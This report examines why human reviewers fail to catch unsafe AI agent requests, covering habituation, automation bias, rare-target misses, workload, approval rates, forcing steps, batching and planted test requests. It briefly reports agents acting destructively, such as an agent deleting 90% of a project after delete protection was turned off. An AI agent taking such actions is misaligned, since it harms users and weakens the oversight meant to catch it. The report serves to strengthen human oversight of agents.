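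A logic chain should make little difference when a reviewer judges a request for a $25 lounge pass, because the reviewer has nothing to work out. It should also make little difference for a command that runs an unfamiliar script if the reviewer can check the stated effect only by reading the script.

Some evidence supports this. In the studies described earlier, explanations helped with law school questions, which people could check against the text, but not with science problems that they couldn't solve. Hossain's results are less clear. The ledger did no better than the log when the violation depended on a link across several steps, even though reconstructing the history should take the most effort in those cases.

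### Faster checks that found no more errors

Making checks easier can save time without improving decisions. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people found errors faster with a design that linked requirements to the agent's steps than with the steps alone. Each of the 12 participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web freely.

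They didn't find more errors, though. The published figures work out to participants having caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each design. Overall accuracy differed slightly only because participants rejected two correct answers when they saw the steps alone.

Worryingly, participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new design. The study had few participants, so the evidence that they found errors faster with the new design is weak, and the evidence on confidence is only slightly stronger.

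Participants who missed an error spent about four minutes on the answer, roughly as long as those who found one.

What people checked may matter more than how long they took. Participants often checked things with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. In the earlier comparison of three summary formats, some people accepted a wrong answer because they could see supporting evidence, and some didn't open all the screenshots.

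The text that people checked could also be wrong. In the first study, a participant added side dishes to a pizza order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket contained only two.

An approval screen could encourage the same mistakes. If it makes the auditor's address easy to confirm but the file's origin hard to trace, reviewers will probably confirm only the address and feel they have checked the request.

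### Checks that could not reveal the defect

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, recorded what people did before they accepted an agent's work. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python worked on six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the automatic checks caught in another two, and had a defect that the checks missed in the remaining two. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

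In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could rerun the example that came with the task or ask the agent to check its work, but neither would necessarily reveal the problem. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. Most of the others were not due to a lack of effort:

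| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Went beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects, one with a general check and one by reading and editing the code. The most common failure came early, when people tested the code but didn't check for likely defects. In five tasks, they had the evidence but didn't realise what it meant.

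Participants rarely knew they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a defect unfixed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. On average, they were almost as confident as when they had fixed the defect.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. People who found a defect also needed time to fix it, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped.

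Programming knowledge seemed to matter more than experience with AI agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience with AI agents did no better than the rest. Success rates also varied widely by defect, from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the refund task.

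A recent failure may have made people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Just six people had the intervening task, so this is weak evidence of how quickly the effect fades.

These participants had minutes instead of seconds, and they could run the code. A reviewer with the invoice request could similarly confirm the auditor's address, open report.csv and check that the figures add up, and all of those checks would pass. The useful check is whether the file contains individual invoices, and it takes only a moment for someone who remembers the restriction.

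A good decision summary can save the reviewer from having to think of that check, but the reviewer may still draw the wrong conclusion.

### Which requests suit a quick answer

People can judge a request quickly when it shows everything that matters and they already know what they want. Of the 34 people in Yan's study who decided on every action, only seven let the assistant post publicly about their trip and 11 let it buy the lounge pass, but 30 let it call the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counted the call as overreach, but many of those 30 may have understood the request and found it helpful.

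A reviewer who knows or can see the rule can also recognize a payment to a forbidden recipient from the request itself. With Hossain's ledger, participants approved 7 of 40 malicious requests of this kind (18%), compared with 22 of 80 that depended on earlier steps (28%). With the log, they approved 10 of 40 (25%) and 29 of 80 (36%). The groups are small, but with both interfaces participants approved a smaller share of the requests to pay forbidden recipients.

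Half a minute is a more realistic time than five seconds for judging requests like the invoice email, even after software has connected the steps. The median decision with the ledger took 33 seconds, and many of the participants who approved malicious requests still needed more time or different help.

A reviewer can't judge a new program, a long code change or the result of a web search in a few seconds. They have to open the work and know what could be wrong with it, and people in these studies often failed even when they had several minutes. What an agent has left out is especially hard to notice. One of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants trusted that the agent had searched thoroughly but said, "I can't really check that." A line such as "All checks passed" makes these requests quicker to judge only if the reviewer can also see what the checks covered.

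An approval gate can hold such an action until someone has time to examine it. Sometimes the software can ask a narrower question instead. Few people could check a long code change in ten seconds, but a project's owner can quickly decide whether an agent may touch the payment system. In the invoice case, the software could ask, "May the auditor see individual invoice rows?" That takes about two seconds to read, and the user already knows the answer. The software would still have to trace the file correctly to determine that the question is needed.

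## Why reviewers come to approve without reading

Most of the reviewers in the experiments so far had only just started reviewing. Hossain and colleagues asked each person for 12 decisions, and Yan's session took about 15 minutes. But according to Anthropic, developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts, so they have usually handled many requests before the one they are reviewing.

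Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, the source of the 13.6% catch rate given earlier, included sessions of this length. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

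That is a steep decline, but it explains few of the failures. If testers had kept catching 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143 and still approved 874. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who had already got through 50 prompts when theirs appeared may have been clicking quickly from the start.

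Older research on warnings, automation and visual search offers four explanations for careless approval: habituation, automation bias, the rarity of bad requests, and workload. Several can affect the same reviewer at once.

### Habituation to a familiar prompt

Habituation is paying less attention to a prompt after seeing it repeatedly. Similar prompts are enough to cause it, even when the reviewer doesn't trust the agent and has a light workload. A software developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones. "So after that, I stopped caring", the developer said.

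The habit can probably carry over from one program to another. In Böhme and Köpsell's 2010 field experiment, *Trained to accept?*, 80,000 users of an online privacy tool each saw one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. Polite requests and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent. The researchers suggested that licence agreements had taught people to accept dialogs blindly, and that wording that broke the pattern made some of them stop and think.

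A reviewer may therefore be habituated before an agent makes its first request, which could be one reason Anthropic's testers caught so little early on. Agents also tend to use the same box for every request, so "Send report.csv to the auditor" looks just like the harmless prompts before it.

People ignore some warnings more than others. Salerno and colleagues cite a large field study of browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt (2013) as part of the evidence that a warning's presentation affects how people respond.

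### Trust in the machine behind the prompt

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Changing the design of the prompt might overcome habituation but not automation bias, because the reviewer would still trust the agent.

The classic experiment is a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), some participants had an automated aid that occasionally failed to warn them of a problem. They missed 41% of those problems, while participants without an aid missed 3%.

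In these cases the aid gave no warning, and people seem to have assumed that nothing was wrong. A decision summary could have the same effect if it usually points out sensitive files. When it doesn't mention the raw rows in report.csv, the reviewer may infer that the file is safe and approve an email they would have questioned without a summary.

Reviewers also come to trust an agent with a good record. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. That is reasonable up to a point, since checking an agent that is nearly always right is mostly wasted effort. But reviewers who have come to trust an agent on routine edits may also check less carefully when it asks to email a confidential file.

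### Missing what is rare

People are more likely to miss something that rarely appears, even if it is no harder to see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed this by having people look for tools in cluttered images, much as a baggage screener looks for knives. According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, making the target rarer can by itself raise miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more.

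Experts also miss more problems when problems are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that breast screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, close to the 5 bad requests per 1,000 in this report's examples. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment by Evans and colleagues in which specialists missed 30% of cancers when cancers were as rare as in the clinic, but 12% of the same cancers when they were common.

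Caruso and colleagues explain that a target's rarity mainly changes how readily people report it, not how well they can recognise it. In signal detection terms, the criterion c changes while the sensitivity d′ stays about the same.

Hossain's results give an idea of how much this could matter. With half the requests malicious, participants using the ledger refused 75.8% of the malicious ones and 14.2% of the good ones, a d′ of about 1.8. If reviewers kept that ability but became more reluctant to refuse, signal detection theory predicts these catch rates:

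| Good requests refused | Malicious requests caught |
|---|---|
| 14.2% (as in the study) | 76% |
| 7% | 62% |
| 3% | 46% |
| 1% | 29% |

A reviewer who refuses only 1% of good requests would approve about 71% of malicious ones, even though they are no worse than before at telling the two apart.

Reluctance to refuse can be the right policy when bad requests are rare. Using the symbols from the earlier cost formula, a reviewer should refuse when what they see is at least K times as likely to come from an unwanted action as from a good one:

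**K = (1 − q)B ÷ qL**

Suppose again that one action in 200 is unwanted (q = 0.5%) and that refusing a good action costs $5 (B). If an unwanted action would lose $50 (L), K is about 20, so the reviewer should refuse only on strong evidence. If it would lose $2,000, K is about 0.5, and the reviewer should refuse even when the evidence slightly suggests the action is fine. A reviewer who has spent the morning approving small edits would need to be far more willing to refuse when the email with report.csv arrives.

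The laboratory effect may not carry over to approval requests, because it depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people became reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned how accurate their answers were. Without feedback, the effect sometimes disappeared, and in some sorting tasks it reversed. Reviewers of agents get uneven feedback. They see an approved test run work, but after approving the invoice email they may never hear that the auditor received the raw rows.

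Researchers also disagree about the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. If they are right, reviewers fail to refuse more because they aren't looking for evidence against an action than because they need strong evidence to refuse it.

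### More requests than anyone can read

Workload can make reviewers approve carelessly even when each request is new and they don't trust the agent. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything." Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to save time.

Hospitals and clinics have long had a similar problem with computer alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted about a fifth of them. (Accepting a reminder means acting on it, so the careless response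 here is to dismiss it.)

The researchers compared two explanations. If clinicians were overloaded, they should accept fewer reminders when they got more of them at once. If they had become desensitised, they should gradually stop responding to each new type of reminder.

The results mostly supported overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that repeated an earlier reminder about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

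This evidence against simple habituation is not conclusive. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own study compared clinicians who happened to get different numbers of reminders, and those who got more may also have received less useful ones.

If the same holds for agents, whether a reviewer reads a request depends more on how many requests arrive during one task, and how many repeat an earlier one, than on how long the reviewer has been working. After six separate requests to read invoices from the same folder, the reviewer would be more likely to approve a seventh request, to email report.csv, without reading it.

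### How developers review their agents

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think the true share is higher, since people were reporting on their own behaviour.

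About three-quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of requests they didn't expect. Checking selectively is a sensible way to save effort, but it would not help much in the invoice case, where the user asked for an email to the auditor and expects one.

Salerno and colleagues warn software makers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because users may be approving out of fatigue or to meet a deadline. This is a problem for Yan's suggestion that software could propose new rules based on a user's past decisions. A user who has clicked "allow" 20 times without reading would be offered a rule that permanently allows such actions.

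The best evidence on behaviour over months comes from code review, where people examine an agent's finished changes before adding them to a project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 reviewers of open-source projects through 11,429 reviews in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, their comments fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79.

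The reviewers did not become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' changes didn't get smaller either, so they were probably not much easier to review.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because reviewers commented less as they approved more. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. All four main agents received updates during the year, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Workload may also have contributed, as the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

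Some users stop reviewing altogether. Of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, 105 involved a failure of user review. These include the 31 cases of uninformative prompts mentioned earlier and 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking (six reports fall into both groups). The researchers say users gave this permission to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In one case, a user turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

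Better reviewing would not have prevented all of this damage. The model's mistakes contributed to it in 168 of the 290 reports, and weaknesses in the surrounding software contributed in 218.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. The company takes the August figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex, and cites it as a reason to hand most approvals to its screening model.

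A high approval rate is also what good reviewing would produce. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 requests should be refused:

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Bad requests caught | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 99.5% | 5 | 0 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses 7% at random | 93% | 0.35 on average | about 70 |
| Catches every bad request but is fussy | 93% | 5 | 65 |

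The approval rate doesn't show how carefully someone reviews. One reviewer who approves 93% of requests may catch all the bad ones, while another with the same rate catches almost none. A perfect reviewer would approve more requests than Claude Code's users do.

A reviewer's approval rate limits how many bad requests they can catch, because they can't catch more than they refuse. If five of 1,000 requests are bad, a reviewer who approves 99.9% refuses only one and lets at least four bad ones through. A reviewer who approves 97% refuses 30, which could include all five.

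Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests, and takes this as evidence that they examine plans more closely. They may well do so, but the difference could reflect what the agent is asking as much as how carefully people read. People can reject a sensible plan because they prefer another approach, whereas they seldom have much reason to object to a command that runs the tests.

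The rise from 93% to 97% between March and August does not show that users became more careless. The agent may have made fewer bad requests, and the mix of users may have changed. People who switch prompts off also drop out of the figures, and by August a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

### Whether experienced users supervise better

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

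Anthropic does not regard this as neglect, because experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work that typically last 45 seconds) compared with about 5% for new users. The company thinks people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

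The figures suggest a change of method, but they don't show that anyone became more vigilant. Suppose that users, regardless of experience, interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each step and 21% when approval is automatic. If all sessions have the same number of turns, raising the share of sessions with automatic approval from 20% to 40% would raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%, even if nobody watched more closely.

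Users' reasons for interrupting don't settle the question either. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic did not count how many did. The most experienced users are those who liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

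Whether watching is good enough depends on the action. On Anthropic's broader platform for developers, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. For the rest, stopping the agent a minute late may do little harm. Emailing report.csv can't be undone, so the user would have to interrupt before the email is sent.

### Measuring mistakes when bad requests are rare

It is not known how often people approve unsafe requests in their own work, where such requests are rare. Anthropic's tester study comes closest to measuring this. Each tester saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and testers approved it 86.4% of the time. In Hossain's study, where half the requests were malicious, participants with a conventional prompt approved 55% of the malicious ones. The difference fits the research on rare targets, but the people and tasks in the two studies were so different that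 rarity may not be the cause.

The testers had none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The commands were also plainly dangerous, and people would probably catch fewer of the less obvious requests, like the invoice email.

Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so we can't tell whether they were reluctant to refuse or couldn't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, as Claude Code's users do in general, their d′ would be about 0.8, well below the 1.3 that Hossain's participants achieved with a conventional prompt. That would suggest that many testers weren't reading the prompts at all.

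Anthropic also has data from real work sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures measure how often such harm occurred, not how often people approved bad requests. Users also chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

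An experiment could isolate the effect of rarity by showing people the same bad requests at different frequencies, but it would take a lot of participants' time. Hossain's study collected 480 decisions on malicious requests by making half of all requests malicious. If only 5 in 1,000 requests were malicious, collecting that many would require 96,000 decisions in total, or about 435 hours at the typical pace for a conventional prompt.

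## Keeping reviewers attentive and testing whether they are

Sending reviewers fewer requests eases overload, but it doesn't make them read the ones that remain. A product can add a step that makes it harder to approve without thinking. It can also mix test requests with the real ones to see whether the reviewer notices. Both take time, and most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work, such as changing recipes with AI advice or searching luggage for weapons.

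### Waiting, or deciding first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a person's quick, habitual answer when they are making a decision. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with 199 people online.

Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered a suggestion with an explanation, but it named the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once. In the forcing designs, participants waited 30 seconds for it, gave their own answer before seeing it, or clicked a button to see it. Other participants worked without AI.

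| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (out of 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI was wrong, people using designs that forced them to think gave more than three times as many correct answers as people using ordinary designs, though they still did far worse than people with no AI. The forcing designs made no difference to overall accuracy. The figures imply that people using them were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for the ordinary designs, so they also rejected some good advice. The three forcing designs did about equally well.

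Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The average difference in liking was small and could be due to chance, but people found the forcing designs more complex. People who liked or trusted a system more also tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. A company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction may therefore choose a poor one.

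The benefit also varied with how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it got both the ingredient and the replacement right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. The others did so 6% of the time with forcing and 3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at getting just the ingredient right.

A forced wait is the easiest of these steps to add to an approval gate, and its cost is easy to estimate. In the earlier cost example, the reviewer approves 40% of unwanted actions. If a 30-second wait cut that by a quarter, as the forcing designs cut acceptance of bad advice about meals, the reviewer would approve 30%. The wait adds $0.50 to the cost of every request, so it saves money only if an unwanted action would cost more than about $1,000.

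Making reviewers wait before they can approve a request may not help if the request is hard to judge. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reviews experiments on searching for rare targets. A delay helped in simple searches, where people had got into the habit of pressing "no target" too quickly, but not in difficult ones. Briefly greying out the "Allow" button could therefore prevent a reflexive click, but it won't show the reviewer what is in report.csv.

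### Later tests gave mixed results

Some later studies found a smaller benefit or none. In the alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who answered before seeing the advice followed bad advice somewhat less often than those who saw the advice first. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, where three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

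*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports that participants who had to write their own response before seeing the AI's found this too much work, and relied on the AI more when the step wasn't required. The researchers suspect that people were making up for the extra effort, and recommend adding the step only when the AI is unsure of its answer. If reviewers behave the same way, a demanding step on one request could make them more careless with the next.

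The kind of question reviewers are asked also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group identified the plan's assumptions from a list that included a false one. A second group considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

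People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and people who answered "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that got no questions. Participants still rated the "what if" questions as more helpful. The assumption questions did not increase mental workload.

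Deciding first is awkward for approvals because the reviewer usually has nothing to decide until the agent makes its request. In the invoice case, though, the user had already decided when they wrote "summary totals only". Hossain's ledger quotes that line at the top as a reminder.

### Asking reviewers to state their grounds

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose that reviewers put their thinking into words before they approve. At high-stakes moments, the software might ask "what assumption does this approval rest on?" or ask what evidence would change the reviewer's mind. Reviewers could also write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which would leave a record for later analysis.

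Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing an agent's work weakens the skills that reviewing requires. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies may train agents on users' approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour confident, oversimplified summaries, which would make careful review even harder.

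The evidence for this loop is incomplete. Some of it comes from developers' accounts of their own experience and from a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, not from people approving actions. Mitchell and colleagues call parts of it early. They don't test their proposals but invite others to.

A required reason can become a formality. A reviewer facing 50 prompts can type "needed for task" 50 times, or have a language model write a better reason. A reviewer who has already decided to approve may also just write a justification for that decision. The company might then take having a written reason for every approval as proof of careful review, which would make the record more misleading than one with only clicks.

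Asking for approval only at high-stakes moments, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, reduces the repetition. Another option is to ask reviewers a question whose answer the software can check. Before releasing report.csv, the gate could display, "Will the auditor see only totals, or individual invoices?" The software would compare the answer with its trace of the file and stop a reviewer who gets it wrong, but this works only if the trace is correct. The method resembles Ghosh's assumption questions, but it has not been tested on approvals.

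Some programs make people type the name of a project before deleting it. This can stop them from deleting the wrong project, because they have to look at the name. It would not help in the invoice case, where the file name "report.csv" is correct but the contents are wrong.

### Changing the prompt, batching requests and adding a reviewer

Designers vary a prompt's appearance to keep reviewers from approving it out of habit. The consent-dialog experiment by Böhme and Köpsell suggests that unfamiliar wording can make some people stop and think. But each new design becomes familiar, and reviewers take longer to check the recipient and buttons properly if these move around. It is safer to keep the layout fixed and change the prompt's appearance only for a reason, such as when a file is about to leave the company.

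Batching an agent's questions replaces many interruptions with one review. *The Decision Packet* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes an agent that stopped 14 times to ask a question while checking websites for broken links. The practitioner now has agents collect such questions on one page, with the evidence and consequences beside each. The page marks the agent's recommendation but does not preselect it, and it records when the reviewer accepted several items with one click.

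In this account, the author answered none of the 15 questions on an early page because the agent had written them in its own jargon, then answered all 15 after a rewrite. The page also has a "Take all remaining" button that ignores the current filter, so a reviewer who displays only the routine items and clicks it would also accept the hidden ones. In one example, the hidden items include an upgrade to a payments service during a freeze.

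A batch could help in the invoice case because the reviewer would see the action that copies raw rows next to the email that would send them. But batching delays the agent, which has to wait or work on something else. A reviewer could also approve a batch of 15 actions as carelessly as a single action.

The evidence conflicts on whether adding a second reviewer helps. Chen and Howe report that in earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, when one person missed a rare target, their partner tended to miss it too. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory study by Kunar and colleagues in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets in simulated mammograms than individuals.

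The value of a second reviewer depends on this overlap. Suppose each reviewer alone catches 60% of unwanted actions and refuses 5% of good ones, and the second sees only what the first approved. If their mistakes are independent, they catch 84% of unwanted actions together. At the costs given earlier, the second review saves more than it costs if an unwanted action would cause a loss of more than about $600. If the second reviewer catches only a fifth of what the first missed, the pair catches 68% and the threshold rises to about $1,800.

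Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and reviewers who don't benefit from the actions they approve. That last condition is hard to meet when the reviewer is the agent's user, who wants the task finished.

### Planted test requests

Operators can plant test requests to check whether reviewers are paying attention, which the steps above don't measure. A test request looks like an ordinary one but contains a mistake the reviewer should catch, and the gate blocks the action even if the reviewer approves it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes such tests for banks' agents. Mitchell and colleagues also propose them, and suggest that a missed test could trigger a break or retraining.

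For example, the gate might show a request to email a list of customers' addresses to a supplier who had asked only for an invoice number. If the reviewer refuses the request, the gate records a catch. If they approve it, the gate records a miss, doesn't send the email and shows them what they overlooked.

The agent should not receive the reviewer's answer to a test, because it might change its plans in response to an event that never happened. If the reviewer clicks "Yes, and don't ask again", the gate must discard that permission. The gate should also reveal the test immediately after a refusal. Otherwise, a reviewer who refuses a genuine attack might assume it was a test and not report it.

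### What airports learned from fake threats

Airports have tested baggage screeners with fake items for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described a new US Federal Aviation Administration system that would add images of guns and other weapons to X-rays of luggage. Officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent. Today such systems typically add a fake item to between 1% and 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report an item, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. In the European Union, screeners who miss too many fake items must take more training.

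Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of these tests at one European airport, with 1.2 million fake items and 728 screeners. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of the real items. A screener one standard deviation above average on fake items had nearly 1.5 times an average screener's odds of catching a real one, which would raise a 79% catch rate to about 85%.

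The tests therefore show which screeners are better, but exaggerate how good they all are, because screeners caught a larger share of the fake items than of the real ones. This may be partly because some fakes are easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and judged 34% to be unrealistic in some way, for instance because a weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay where no attacker would put it. Screeners could learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons.

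Screeners caught a larger share of the fake items over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether they had improved or were just recognizing images they had seen before. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake item.

For agents, this suggests basing planted requests on real mistakes and replacing the requests often. The requests also need to cover the mistakes that matter. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which frequent tools helped people find other, rarer tools, but frequent water bottles did not help them find rare guns. Planting requests to delete an entire disk may similarly do little to help a reviewer catch the email with report.csv.

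### How many tests are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted requests, or 70%. The true catch rate could be much higher or lower. One standard way to calculate a 95% interval, with p as the share caught, n as the number of tests and z = 1.96, is:

**[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

With p = 0.7 and n = 20, this gives an interval of about 48% to 85%. The reviewer may miss anywhere from about one in seven bad requests to about half. A colleague who caught 17 of 20 would have an interval of about 64% to 95%, so these scores don't establish which reviewer is better.

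More tests narrow the range slowly. If one request in 100 is a test and the reviewer handles 50 requests a day, it would take this long:

| Tests caught | 95% interval | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% | 40 |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% | 200 |
| 280 of 400 | 65% to 74% | 800 |

Airports have the same problem despite testing far more often. Buser and colleagues calculate a reliability score, the share of the differences between screeners' results that reflects real differences in skill. A score of 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication, required 93 fake items per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last, when more screeners had close to perfect results. They recommend a score of at least 0.8 before a result has consequences for a screener. In the last half-year that required 324 items, and 82% of screeners saw fewer.

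An operator with a small team should therefore use planted requests to judge its approval process, not to rank people. Twenty reviewers taking five tests each produce 100 results, which is enough to compare two versions of a summary if the difference between them is large. The calculation also assumes that all tests are equally hard. If they aren't, a reviewer who gets the easy ones will look better than they are.

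A reviewer can also catch every test by refusing every request. The airport data had no usable count of false alarms, because screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid. An operator of agents can estimate false alarms by checking a sample of the real requests that reviewers refused.

### How planting changes what reviewers expect

Planting bad requests as tests makes bad requests more common. If 5 of 1,000 real requests are unwanted and the operator adds 10 tests, reviewers should refuse 15 of 1,010 requests, or 1.5% instead of 0.5%. Because people are more likely to miss problems that are rare, the tests could improve the performance they are supposed to measure.

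Chen and Howe tested a far larger change in the laboratory. In one arrangement, two people searched each image, and 4% of the images contained a target. In the other, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that all had a planted target, which raised the share to 44%. With the planted targets, people caught more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with a target from those without did not convincingly improve. The participants knew about the planted targets, so the method does not seem to depend on secrecy. Each of the two experiments had only 14 searchers.

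Short bursts of trials with frequent targets can have a similar effect. Chen and Howe describe a luggage experiment by Wolfe and colleagues with 1,000 trials in which 2% of bags held a target. Adding ten blocks of 40 trials, with targets in half the bags and feedback on every trial, kept people from missing more of the rare targets, although false alarms rose. Later studies of professional baggage screeners and of specialists checking for cervical cancer found that bursts also improved people's ability to tell targets from harmless items. But the effect can wear off within a few dozen trials.

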